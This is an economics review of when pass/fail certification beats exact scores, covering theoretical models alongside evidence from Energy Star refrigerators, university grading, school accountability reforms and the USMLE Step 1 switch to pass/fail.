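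Bertola compares the theory with the results of an economics exam in which students needed 12 points from 22 multiple-choice questions. About 47% passed. The scores fit a mixture of two bell curves, one with about a third of the students and an average of 6.8 points, the other with about two thirds and an average of 13.2. Bertola interprets the first group as hoping for a lucky pass and the second as guarding against an unlucky fail. But a class that simply contained two kinds of student would produce the same pattern, so the scores support the model only weakly. The exam illustrates more clearly how hard it is to improve accuracy, since adding another 11 questions would reduce the standard deviation of the error only from about 10% of the marks to about 8%.

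Bertola's results weaken one argument for strict standards. Xiao's certifier can push agents almost to the point of giving up, but an examiner with an imprecise exam has to stop well short of it. Because Bertola takes the format as given, these results are not a reason to prefer pass/fail to exact scores.

### Testing inputs instead of outputs

To avoid punishing bad luck, a certifier could check agents' inputs, such as hours of training or the use of approved procedures. Camboni and Carnehl (2025), in *Inputs or Outputs*, found a reason to check inputs even in a model without luck. Able agents can meet an output standard with little effort, even though their effort is the most productive.

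Suppose half the agents have a productivity of 1 and the other half 2. Output is productivity times input, and an input of e costs e²/2. Employers want output.

- Full disclosure of output leads the two groups to supply 1 and 4, an average of 2.5.
- The best output test has a pass mark of 8. Only the more productive agents meet it, so the average is 4.
- A test that requires an input of 3 leads the groups to supply 3 and 6, an average of 4.5. A pass pays 4.5, which just covers the cost of the input.

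The input test can fail if employers assume that anyone who passes has low productivity. They will then pay only 3 for a pass, but the input costs 4.5, so nobody takes the test and employers never see evidence that would correct their assumption. An output test avoids this problem because employers know that every agent who passes has supplied at least the pass mark.

A certifier that fears such pessimism can combine the two. Camboni and Carnehl show that the best pass/fail test then passes agents who either reach a high output or reach a lower output and meet an input requirement. The lower output guarantees that a pass has some minimum value. The high output is set so that the most productive agents will choose to reach it even if employers pay only that minimum. Once employers can count on those agents passing, the input requirement leads moderately productive agents to exert more effort.

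With more than two grades, an optimistic certifier still tests only inputs, and a cautious one still combines inputs and outputs. The paper thus changes the advice on what to measure more than the advice on how finely to report. Both tests require the certifier to observe inputs, which is easier for building materials than for a student's concentration.

### When applying is costly and quality is fixed

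A firm that wants an environmental label has to fill in forms, pay for laboratory tests and wait. If the quality of its product is already fixed, the certifier has no effort to encourage and only needs to inform buyers. *Coarse Grades* shows that full disclosure is never the best choice in this case when certification is voluntary and costly for the applicant, because too few firms apply.

The certifier in this model wants to minimize the average squared gap between true quality and buyers' estimates of it. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, firms know their own quality, and applying costs 0.4. Under exact reporting, a firm of quality 0.8 gets 0.4 after paying to apply. Buyers also pay 0.4 for an uncertified product when every firm below 0.8 stays out, so only the top fifth apply.

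| Rating | Share of firms that apply | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No certification | 0% | 0.083 |
| Exact quality | 20% | 0.043 |
| Pass/fail at 0.5 | 50% | 0.021 |
| Pass from 0.4, exact quality from 0.8 | 60% | 0.011 |

A firm of quality 0.5 would not pay to have its exact quality published, but it will pay for a pass that it shares with better firms, since buyers value the pass at 0.75. Buyers also learn more about the uncertified firms when this firm is certified.

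The last rating in the table is an "honours" scheme. Unlike lower censorship, it gives the same grade to all firms that pass without honours. The paper proves that either an honours scheme or a plain pass/fail test is always best. Exact reporting can be improved by offering a common pass to firms just below and just above the point where applying becomes worthwhile. This group is tiny, so buyers lose almost no accuracy about its members, but their estimate for the firms left uncertified improves noticeably.

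How much detail to give about the best firms depends on the cost of applying. As that cost approaches zero, the honours group expands to include almost everyone. In the example, pass/fail beats exact reporting only if applying costs more than about 0.31, and the honours scheme beats both at any cost below 0.5. If low quality is more common, with a density that falls linearly to zero, pass/fail becomes the best rating once the cost exceeds about 0.41, because a pass is then attractive only if the pass group includes the strongest firms. If high quality is more common, with a density that rises linearly from zero, exact reporting attracts no applicants once the cost reaches one third, while a pass/fail test can still attract some at any cost below two thirds.

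If this explanation is right, mandatory labels should give more detail than voluntary ones. Only five of the 174 voluntary environmental labels in developed countries with available grading data gave exact results or more than a few grades, while all five mandatory labels did. Five mandatory labels is a small sample, and governments may differ from private certifiers in other ways, but the pattern is consistent with the model.

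### When sellers choose the test

Sellers often choose their own test and decide afterwards whether to show the result. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies a seller who initially knows no more than the buyers, such as a technology firm about to test a prototype. The test may produce no verifiable result, so a seller with a bad result can pretend to have none. Buyers learn which test the seller took only if the seller shows a result.

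Suppose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and tests produce no result 20% of the time. If buyers expect a pass mark of 0.57, they pay 0.78 for a pass and 0.35 to a seller who shows nothing. The seller receives 0.50 on average, the same as the average quality. But a seller who secretly takes an easier test, with a pass mark of 0.35, can expect 0.519. Buyers pay 0.675 for a pass on this test, and showing nothing still earns 0.35 because buyers who are shown nothing do not know about the switch.

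Sellers therefore keep moving to easier tests until the price for showing nothing is as low as any test could make it. DeMarzo and colleagues call this the minimum principle. In the example, the pass mark and the price for showing nothing are then both 0.31, and no seller can gain by secretly switching tests.

The principle also explains why pass/fail tests become common. The price a seller gets without showing a result depends only on which results sellers hide. Splitting the revealed results into finer grades does not change that price, so a seller gains nothing from it on average. If a simple test is cheaper or more likely to produce a result, sellers will use it. Their choice is not evidence that the test serves buyers best, and DeMarzo and colleagues note that more grades would inform buyers better.

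A planner who wanted accurate prices would also set a stricter standard. With a pass mark of 0.31, a product of quality 0.35 sells for about 0.65, although its quality is much closer to that of the products that fail. The best pass mark for accuracy is 0.57, halfway between the price for passing and the price for showing nothing. Raising the mark from 0.31 to 0.57 reduces the average squared error in prices from 0.054 to 0.041. If the planner bans easier tests, sellers will choose the easiest test still allowed.

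A stricter minimum has another advantage when sellers face different testing costs. It raises the price for showing nothing, so fewer sellers test and less money is spent on testing. Fewer tests also mean less information, but this loss is negligible for a small increase in the minimum, because the price for showing nothing was already at its lowest point, near which it hardly changes.

*Coarse Grades* and DeMarzo and colleagues both predict pass/fail tests for products of fixed quality, but only *Coarse Grades* treats them as a service to buyers, because the two assume different parties design the test. A regulator that sees mostly pass/fail certificates in a market would want to know whether certifiers chose that format to attract reluctant firms or sellers chose it for their own benefit.

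### When effort only proves quality

Whitmeyer's case against exact certification, where agents spend effort only to prove a quality they already have, rests on a formula for what a distinction costs. Rank agents by quality from q = 0 at the bottom to q = 1 at the top, and let S(q) be what a unit of effort costs the agent at q. A boundary between two labels at position q then costs the population

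L(q) × (the jump in reward at the boundary), where L(q) = ∫_q^1 S(t) dt / S(q).

Everyone above a boundary bears the cost of deterring imitators, so the share of agents who bear it falls from nearly all to nearly none as the boundary moves from the bottom to the top. In the earlier example, with qualities from 1 to 2, a jump in reward of 0.01 costs about 0.007 per agent if it occurs at the bottom and about 0.001 if it occurs at the 90th percentile.

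Merging the bottom twentieth of agents instead of the bottom tenth saves about half as much spending, but it cuts the squared error from treating the merged agents alike to one eighth. The saving therefore exceeds the loss if the merged group is small enough, however much the label's users value accuracy. This does not work at the top, where there is almost no spending to save.

This result rules out full disclosure but does not favour a plain pass/fail test. Whitmeyer gives conditions under which the best design merges agents at the bottom into one group and certifies everyone else exactly. One condition is that an improvement in reputation benefits agents with a good reputation no more than it benefits agents without one.

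### Competition for rank

Students may care more about their rank than their score. Suppose a strong student scores 70 without working and 90 with work, while a weak one scores 40 without working and 60 with work. Each values ranking first at 1, a tie at 0.5 and ranking second at 0, and loses 0.2 by working. If the teacher publishes exact scores, the strong student ranks first whether or not either of them works, so neither has a reason to work.

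With a pass mark of 85, the strong student now ties with the weak one by idling and wins by working, so working is worth an extra 0.5 and costs 0.2. A pass mark of 50 gets the weak student to work instead, since passing turns a certain loss into a tie. The contest was too one-sided under exact scores, and either pass mark makes it closer.

According to *Coarse Grades*, Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010) used this kind of argument to show that letter grades can get the most effort from students who care about status and differ in ability. The students then have to compete for a limited number of good grades. The difference in ability matters because if the two students were closely matched, exact scores would already give each a good reason to work.

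Goel considers contests in which the certifier grades agents by rank and each grade is worth whatever the market infers from it about ability. Each agent has a private cost m, between 0 and 1, per unit of effort. Everyone works harder when the prize for coming first improves, and less hard when the prize for coming last does. Improving the prizes in between has mixed effects, because it gives weaker agents something within reach but gives the strongest agents a fallback.

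Goel's formulas show how the balance depends on the population. The table gives the change in average effort when three agents compete and one prize rises by 1. The density of costs is 2m in the first population, so high costs are more common, and 0.75m^(−1/4) in the second, so low costs are more common.

| Prize that rises by 1 | Mostly high-cost agents | Mostly low-cost agents |
|---|---|---|
| First | +0.53 | +1.80 |
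| Second | +0.27 | −0.60 |
| Third | −0.80 | −1.20 |

Each column adds up to zero, because raising all three prizes equally gives nobody a reason to do better.

When a certifier puts two ranks in the same grade, both earn the average of what they would have earned separately, so coarser grades make the prizes more equal. If sharper competition raises effort, the best scheme is either a full ranking or a leaderboard that ranks the top agents and groups the rest. If sharper competition among the middle ranks lowers effort, the best scheme has at most three grades.

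The benefit of coarse grading can be small. Suppose four agents compete for ranks worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the share of agents with costs below m is 1 − √(1 − m), so many agents have costs close to the maximum. Giving the second- and third-ranked agents the same grade then raises average effort only from 2.08 to 2.10.

In every population Goel considers, the best scheme identifies the top performer. A pass/fail test that several agents pass is therefore never best in this model, although it can be in the two-student example above. Goel grades on rank alone, whereas the pass mark in that example is an absolute score. Unlike grading by rank, an absolute mark can make a strong student who idles look no better than a weak one.

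Whitmeyer's argument for merging a small group at the bottom also holds in a winner-take-all contest where the designer counts effort as a cost.

The table lists how each work changes the basic model and what follows for the choice of rating.

| Work | Assumption changed | Verdict on pass/fail and disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Saeedi and Shourideh | Luck affects results | Full disclosure gets the most effort if better results are stronger evidence of effort; risk, window dressing and redistribution favour hiding part of the range |
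| Bertola | The exam contains error | No comparison; a strict pass mark needs an accurate exam |
| Camboni and Carnehl | The certifier can test inputs | No general ranking; pass/fail should cover inputs, with an output minimum if employers may be pessimistic |
| *Coarse Grades* | Quality is fixed and applying is costly | Pass/fail or an honours scheme beats full disclosure |
| DeMarzo and colleagues | The seller picks the test and can hide the result | Pass/fail prevails if it is cheaper or more reliable, but with too low a standard |
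| Whitmeyer | Effort only proves a fixed quality | Merging a small bottom group beats full disclosure |
| Dubey and Geanakoplos | Students care about status | Coarse grades can beat exact scores if abilities differ |
| Goel | Grades depend on rank | Identify the top performer; the cost distribution decides how finely to grade the rest |

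## What schools, product labels and seller badges show

The model predicts that agents will bunch at the threshold. Some of those who find the threshold too hard to reach will give up, and those who could exceed it will stop there unless the rating rewards them for going further. Refrigerator manufacturers bunch very clearly, while university students hardly bunch at all. The evidence on giving up and stopping early is harder to interpret, partly because schools and exam boards rarely change a rating without changing something else too.

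### Bunching at the threshold

Energy Star is the United States Environmental Protection Agency's voluntary label for products that use little energy. To qualify, a refrigerator had to use at least 10% less electricity than the legal maximum for its type until January 2004, 15% less until April 2008, and 20% less for several years after that. Houde (2022), in *Bunching with the Stars*, tracked the full-size models on sale in the United States from 2003 to 2011. The models tended to either just meet the legal maximum or just qualify for the label. Few did better than the label required.

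The second group moved whenever the agency moved the mark, so a natural stopping point in refrigerator technology is unlikely to explain the bunching. The agency usually announced a stricter mark a year ahead. Manufacturers brought out models that met the new mark within a year of the announcement, and once it took effect they dropped the models that lost the star. Houde estimates that the star raised a refrigerator's price by between 1% and 6%, which gave manufacturers a good reason to keep up.

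This is close to what the model predicts for a pass/fail test, but American refrigerators also carry the mandatory EnergyGuide label, which gives each one's estimated running cost. If all buyers read it, they would learn nothing new from the Energy Star label, and manufacturers could charge more for any improvement, whether above or below its threshold.

Many buyers do not read exact information about energy costs. Houde found three kinds of buyer. Some look at energy costs and ignore the Energy Star label, some rely on the label and will pay far more for it than they save on electricity, and many ignore both. If the second kind is common enough, manufacturers have reason to bunch their products at the label's minimum standard. Buyers who ignore exact information weaken the incentive it is supposed to create, as did the employers Bishop studied, who made little use of school records.

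A simple badge may reduce the use of a detailed rating. *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information* (Houde, 2018) suggests that the star may help some people pay attention to energy use but lead others to skip the more accurate label. An earlier version, *How Consumers Respond to Environmental Certification and the Value of Energy Information* (2014), put the cost of imperfectly informed buyers at $12 to $17 per refrigerator sold. The model assumes that employers always understand whatever the certifier publishes, so it cannot capture this effect.

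The refrigerator data are also a limited test of the theory, in which able agents pass and weak ones fail. The same manufacturers tended to sell both starred and unstarred refrigerators, so the star does not separate able firms from weak ones. Houde argues that each firm offers both kinds to charge more to the customers who value the star.

Manufacturers could also reach the mark without making a refrigerator more efficient in the ordinary sense, because the legal maximum depends on its volume, the position of its freezer and whether it has an ice maker. Houde finds that manufacturers took advantage of this when they designed their models. The bunching is therefore strong evidence that firms aim at the mark, but it is a poor measure of how much electricity the star saves. Houde also raises the possibility that firms may hold back better designs so that the agency will not tighten the requirement,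 which would explain some of the shortage of models above the mark.

Letter grades give nearly the opposite result. Grant and Green (2009), in *The Simple Economics of Thresholds*, obtained gradebooks from five instructors at two Texas universities. Each instructor's gradebooks covered more than 650 students, from various years between 1998 and 2007. The courses were required for business students and included accounting, microeconomics and statistics. Students needed an average of 90% for an A, 80% for a B, 70% for a C and 60% for a D. They could work out how close they were to the next grade before the final exam, which usually counted for about a quarter of the course grade.

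If grade thresholds motivated students, those just short of one should have done unusually well in the final, and course averages should have clustered just above 60, 70, 80 and 90. By chance, about a fifth of averages would fall in the lowest two points of each ten-point band. After the final, the share was not significantly above a fifth for any of the four instructors whose results Grant and Green present in detail. Scores in the final rarely differed from the general trend by more than two points, and the difference was never significant for students just below a threshold.

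An earlier study by Oettinger did find bunching, in a microeconomics course at the University of Texas at Austin. The course had stronger students, and its final exam counted for 40% of the grade. Grant and Green report that even there, the thresholds raised scores on the final by only about one point on average and three at most. A one-point gain on the final adds 0.4 of a point to the course average.

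A manufacturer can measure a refrigerator's electricity use and change the design until it meets the standard, but a student has much less control over a grade. A student averaging 78 before a final worth a quarter of the course needs 86 on the final to finish with 80. That is eight points above the student's average, and luck makes the result hard to predict. Grant and Green calculate that even with 200 multiple-choice questions, a C student's course average has a standard deviation of three points. With that much noise, several extra hours of study change the odds of a B only modestly, which is consistent with the models with luck in the previous section.

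The size of the reward also matters. One grade in one course makes little difference to a student's record, so weak effects at these thresholds do not imply that students ignore grades. In *High-Stakes Grades and Student Behavior*, Hvidman and Sievertsen studied a reform that converted high-school students' existing grades to a new scale, lowering some students' averages without revealing anything new about their work. Those students did better in later assessments and were more likely to complete a university programme. In a field experiment, *Does Relative Grading Help Male Students?*, Onderstal, Czibor and colleagues compared absolute grades with grades based on rank. The grading method made little difference to preparation or exam results except among marginal students, whom a threshold should affect most.

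Grant and Green cannot tell whether students near a threshold did not study more or studied more to no effect. All their students received letter grades, so the data cannot show how hard they would have worked for exact scores. Harvard's president explained in 1885 that letter-style groups would reduce the competition for marks that percentages had encouraged, so Harvard, at least, did not adopt the groups as an incentive.

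### Giving up below the threshold

A firm that sells a refrigerator that just meets the legal limit on energy use next to a starred model has decided to serve two kinds of customer. It hasn't given up on quality, even though it spent nothing on the basic model's efficiency beyond what the law requires. Experiments with people are a better test of whether agents give up.

The most useful experiment took place in Stockholm in 2013. For *Grades and Rank* (2014), Jalava, Joensen and Pellas gave a ten-minute mathematics test to 1,045 sixth-graders in 47 classes at 17 schools. Within each class, they randomly handed out five versions of the test. The questions were identical, but each version had a different note at the top about the reward. No pupil knew what the others had been promised. The table shows each version's effect, relative to the version that promised nothing, among the 378 pupils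 who took the test in April, near the end of their school year.

| What the paper promised | Effect on April scores, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| A grade from A to F, with the points needed for each | No significant effect |
| A certificate for 18 points or more out of 22 | About one third |
| An A for the three best pupils in the class | Between one third and one half |
| A prize for the three best pupils in the class | Nearly one half |

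The certificate is a pass/fail test with a pass mark of 18 points, which is also the lowest score for a B on the A to F scale. Only girls responded significantly to the certificate.

Another 667 pupils took the same test in August and September, at the beginning of sixth grade, before teachers had covered some of the material. Their average score was 13.0 points, compared with 14.9 in April, so 18 points was harder to reach. None of the four rewards raised average scores significantly this time, but they increased the chance that a pupil would score in the bottom tenth by 3 to 5 percentage points.

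As predicted, the certificate made girls who could hope to reach the mark try harder and made some of the others stop trying. In the combined April and autumn results, it raised girls' chance of scoring in the top quarter by 11 to 14 percentage points but lowered their chance of scoring above the bottom tenth by 5 points.

In one respect the result is worse than the model predicts. In the model, an agent who gives up supplies nothing, but would have supplied nothing without a rating either. The weakest Swedish pupils would have made some effort without any reward, and the offer of a reward they could not get seems to have discouraged them. Jalava and colleagues suggest that the rewards weakened pupils' own interest in the task. If so, a strict standard does more harm in a school than the model implies, because the school also loses the work that pupils would have done for its own sake.

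Pupils did not know the test was coming, so the experiment measured only their effort during the ten minutes and not how much they would study over months. Nobody outside the classroom saw the results, so a good result had no market value. The April and autumn pupils were different children, and some of the autumn classes had only just formed. Jalava and colleagues also looked at many subgroups and parts of the score distribution, so some of the smaller effects could be due to chance.

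The No Child Left Behind Act, a 2002 federal law, judged American schools largely by the share of their pupils who reached a "proficient" score. A school under such a rule gains nothing from helping a pupil who will fall short anyway, so it may neglect that pupil. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) studied reading and mathematics scores in Chicago after this law and a similar 1996 reform by the school district. Both reforms noticeably raised scores for pupils in the middle of the achievement distribution but not for those at the bottom.

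The theory predicts this pattern if teachers choose whom to help. The comparison is with the years before each reform, so it does not show how the same pupils would have done under a rating that gave credit for every improvement.

England later replaced a threshold with something closer to that kind of rating. Until 2016 its main measure of a secondary school was the share of pupils who got a C or better in at least five GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. Schools therefore gained most by moving pupils from a D to a C. The government then introduced Progress 8, which gives a school credit for better grades at every level, after allowing for how well its pupils were doing when they arrived.

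FFT Education Datalab's *School accountability and fairness* (2020) reports a survey of more than 400 school leaders and teachers. Their answers suggest that extra teaching generally shifted from borderline pupils to those who were falling behind. The report also found that exam results moved in the same direction. Pupils below the borderline gained 0.07 standard deviations in English and mathematics and those above it gained 0.01, while borderline pupils made less relative progress than before.

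A gain of 0.07 standard deviations is about an eighth of a grade in each of the two subjects. The gain grew in each of the first three years, so it may not have reached its full size. England also reformed the exams around the same time, so it is difficult to credit the whole gain to Progress 8. Schools also still had a reason to care about the old borderline. FFT Education Datalab points out that colleges and employers continued to ask for a C, now called a 4, in English and mathematics, and ignored progress scores.

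The Chicago and English results together are fairly good evidence that thresholds draw help away from the weakest pupils. In the model, the weakest pupils themselves stop working, which these results don't show. Betts and Grogger's finding that stricter grading lowered graduation in some groups comes closer to showing this.

In 2011, Sweden's compulsory schools went from three passing grades to five. Collins and Lundstedt (2024), in *The effects of more informative grading on student outcomes*, found that students graded on the finer scale were less likely to graduate from high school, graduate from its academic tracks, or enrol in science and technology courses. These results complicate the idea that coarse grades discourage weak students, since a finer scale might then be expected to help them.

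The data cover all Swedish schoolchildren. Collins and Lundstedt compared neighbouring groups on either side of a cut-off and checked whether the difference between them changed with the reform, so the result is unlikely to simply reflect a general trend. But they describe the new grades mainly as better feedback to students about themselves, whereas agents in the model already know their own ability. A Swedish student who used to get a plain pass might now find out that it was a weak one, and choose an easier path or leave. The finding is a reason to be careful about finer grades for young people who are still working out what they are good at. It has less bearing on firms, which usually know their own costs.

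### Stopping at the threshold

The best-known case for the third prediction is Step 1 of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which American medical students usually take before their clinical training. The exam used to report a numerical score as well as a pass or fail. Hospitals widely used the scores to compare applicants for residencies, the posts in which new doctors train in a specialty. From 26 January 2022, candidates received only a pass or a fail. In the model's terms, the certifier switched from a minimum standard with exact scores above it to a plain pass/fail test.

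Such a change should lead strong students to prepare less. In the basic model this would not affect the pass rate, but if luck affects scores, the pass rate should fall too. Suppose chance moves a student's score with a standard deviation of 6 points. A student who prepares to a level 12 points above the pass mark fails about 2% of the time. If that student prepares to only 8 points above it, the risk of failing rises to about 9%.

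Pass rates did fall. The table shows the percentage of first-time candidates who passed, according to USMLE's *Performance Data*. MD and DO are the two kinds of American medical degree.

| Year | MD schools | DO schools | Schools elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 98 | 96 | 87 |
| 2021 | 96 | 94 | 82 |
| 2022 | 93 | 89 | 74 |
| 2023 | 92 | 87 | 72 |
| 2024 | 91 | 86 | 73 |
| 2025 | 93 | 89 | 75 |

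(Canadian schools count with the American ones until 2024 and with the others in 2025.)

Among candidates from MD schools, the share who failed rose from 4% in 2021 to 7% in 2022, the year USMLE stopped reporting scores. But the rise may have other causes. Pass rates had already fallen between 2020 and 2021, and the pandemic had disrupted these students' courses. USMLE also raised the pass mark from 194 to 196 on the day of the switch. It warns that many candidates changed their test dates around that time, so those who sat the exam at a given time of year were not the usual group.

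The rise in the mark is probably too small to explain all of the drop. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points and 4% of candidates were below 194, about 5% would be below 196. That would explain one of the three extra percentage points. This is only a rough estimate, because the lowest scores may not follow a bell curve.

Step 2 Clinical Knowledge, the next exam in the series, still reports a score, and its pass rate for first-time candidates from MD schools stayed at 98% or 99% throughout. If the pandemic had left students generally weaker, that rate might have fallen. However, most people who take Step 2 have already passed Step 1, and they now have more reason to prepare for Step 2 because they can still stand out on it. The change to Step 1 may therefore have moved effort to Step 2 without reducing the total.

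The number of first-time candidates from schools outside the United States and Canada rose by 30% between 2021 and 2022, from 16,952 to 22,030. Their pass rate fell more than any other group's. Some may have been weaker candidates who would not have risked a low score but were willing to try for a pass. That would fit the argument in *Coarse Grades* that a pass attracts people whom an exact rating puts off. Others may have been catching up after the pandemic. Either way, part of the fall in this column may come from a change in who took the exam.

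Pass rates don't directly measure effort. Denton and Gray (2026), in *Change in Medical Student Preparation for USMLE Step 1 after the Transition*, used a more direct measure, the number of practice questions students completed. Their medical school, which the University of Queensland runs with Ochsner Health in New Orleans, pays for a large online question bank and can see how much its students use it. In early November, students must pass a readiness test that predicts Step 1 results, and they then study on their own until they take Step 1 in December or January. The study covers 256 students from the last three years of scored exams and 193 from the first three years of pass/fail. The table shows the average number of questions completed by those who passed the readiness test.

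| Period | With scores (2019–2021) | Pass/fail only (2022–2024) |
|---|---|---|
| July to October | 2,031 | 2,553 |
| November and December | 1,702 | 1,088 |
| Total | 3,733 | 3,641 |

Once scores no longer mattered, students did 36% fewer questions in the last two months, and less than half as many in December alone. Under the old system, they practiced more and more right up to the exam. This strongly suggests that students now work until they have good evidence that they will pass and then ease off.

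The total amount of practice hardly changed, though, because the later students did more in the first four months. This shift in timing is a milder response than the model predicts. First-time failures at the school rose from 8 in 256 to 14 in 193, but these numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion. The question bank is also only one way of studying, and the school is unusual in requiring the readiness test. Without that test, students would be less sure of passing and might keep working longer.

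Before 2018, the medical school at Aalborg University in Denmark marked fourth-year exams pass/fail in winter and on a seven-point grade scale in summer. A reform that year put all fourth-year exams on the grade scale and switched fifth-year exams from grades to pass/fail. In *Pass/Fail Versus Tiered Grades and Academic Performance in Undergraduate Medical Education*, Modrau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) compared 7,164 exams taken between 2015 and 2023. Students failed 3.3% of the pass/fail exams and 2.0% of the graded ones.

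Examiners' discretion may explain why more Danish students failed under pass/fail, although the result resembles Step 1, where failures also rose when there was nothing to gain above the pass mark. Most of the Danish exams were oral, and examiners had some discretion. With grades, they could give a weak student the lowest passing grade, but with pass/fail they had to choose between a full pass and a fail. Modrau and colleagues think this may have led examiners to fail more people. If the lowest passing grade is counted as a fail, the gap between the two systems is no longer statistically significant. This explanation is less likely for Step 1, because USMLE adjusts scores for the difficulty of each version of the exam and holds everyone to the same mark.

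Modrau and colleagues also report that grades in the final licensing exam did not change, and conclude that pass/fail grading did not harm what students had learned by the end. But those grades begin in 2019, after the reform, and include few, if any, students who took their fifth year under the old system, so a steady average since then is weak evidence for the conclusion. The exams that alternated between the two systems are a better comparison because the same courses used both. Students failed 9 of 497 pass/fail exams and 4 of 491 graded ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

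England's experience gives some idea of how much a threshold lowers strong pupils' achievement. When Progress 8 began to reward schools for improving strong pupils' grades as well, those pupils gained almost nothing. Either schools had not been neglecting them much or the new reward made little difference. Strong pupils had their own reasons to work throughout, because universities and employers still saw their individual grades, whereas the agents in the model can show only that they passed.

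Across these cases, the tendency to stop at the pass mark is clearest where going further brings no reward and agents can tell they will pass. Refrigerator makers know how much energy their machines use, and students in New Orleans can judge from their readiness test. The effect is smaller or harder to find where agents have someone else to impress or cannot tell how close they are to the mark.

### The comparisons that are missing

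Few studies compare pass/fail with fuller disclosure for the same agents. The Stockholm experiment comes closest. In April its certificate had a significant effect and its A to F grades did not, but this does not establish that one works better than the other. With about 75 pupils in each group, the margin of error for comparing two groups is roughly a third of a standard deviation, as large as the certificate's estimated effect. The grades also fall short of full disclosure because they place pupils in six bands instead of reporting exact scores.

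A trial that could reliably detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation would need nearly 1,600 students for each type of rating, and more if it assigned whole schools rather than individual students. Assigning whole schools is probably necessary for a fair test, because employers have to know which rule produced a result before they can decide what it is worth. An experiment in which nobody outside the classroom sees the grades cannot test the part of the theory about the market.

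Some of the necessary data already exist. Step 1's pass mark is still a number on the old scale, so its administrators must be able to place candidates relative to it. If they published the distribution of results from before and after January 2022, schools could see whether strong students now score closer to the pass mark or only the weakest students score lower. The pass rate cannot distinguish these two cases, which have very different implications for a school deciding whether to report scores.

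Online marketplaces are even better placed to compare pass/fail badges with full disclosure. A site that gives a badge to sellers who meet a service standard usually records each seller's late deliveries and complaints, whether or not it shows them to buyers. It could show the exact records in some product categories and only the badge in others, then track the same sellers across both. It would still have to check that buyers read the records, since many ignore the running cost on a refrigerator's label.

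Simulation can fill some of the gap. In a 2013 draft of the refrigerator study, Houde estimated a model of the market and concluded that Energy Star performed "surprisingly well" on economic efficiency. In the published version, Houde instead used a model to estimate who would pay if manufacturers had to buy a licence for the star, and found that nearly all of the cost would fall on consumers. Neither version compares the star with the best rating the agency could have designed.

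None of these studies estimates the density of ability, although the choice between the ratings depends on whether it rises or falls. Grant and Green's course averages roughly follow a bell curve with a mean between 70 and 80. This might suggest that the density of ability has a single peak, which would support a minimum standard with exact scores above it. But scores reflect ability directly only if costs rise in a particular way, and nobody has measured how quickly the cost of a better mark rises for these students. Some medical schools could begin to measure this because they hold both practice records and, for the years before 2022, Step 1 scores for the same people. They would still have to separate students who did little practice because they learn quickly from those who did little because they had given up.

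A certifier can also learn how many people are close to its standard by raising the standard, changing nothing else, and counting how many no longer meet it. The USMLE could have done this when it raised its passing score from 194 to 196. But it stopped reporting scores on the same day, so the extra failures in 2022 include both students who failed because the mark rose and students who failed because they had stopped aiming well above it.
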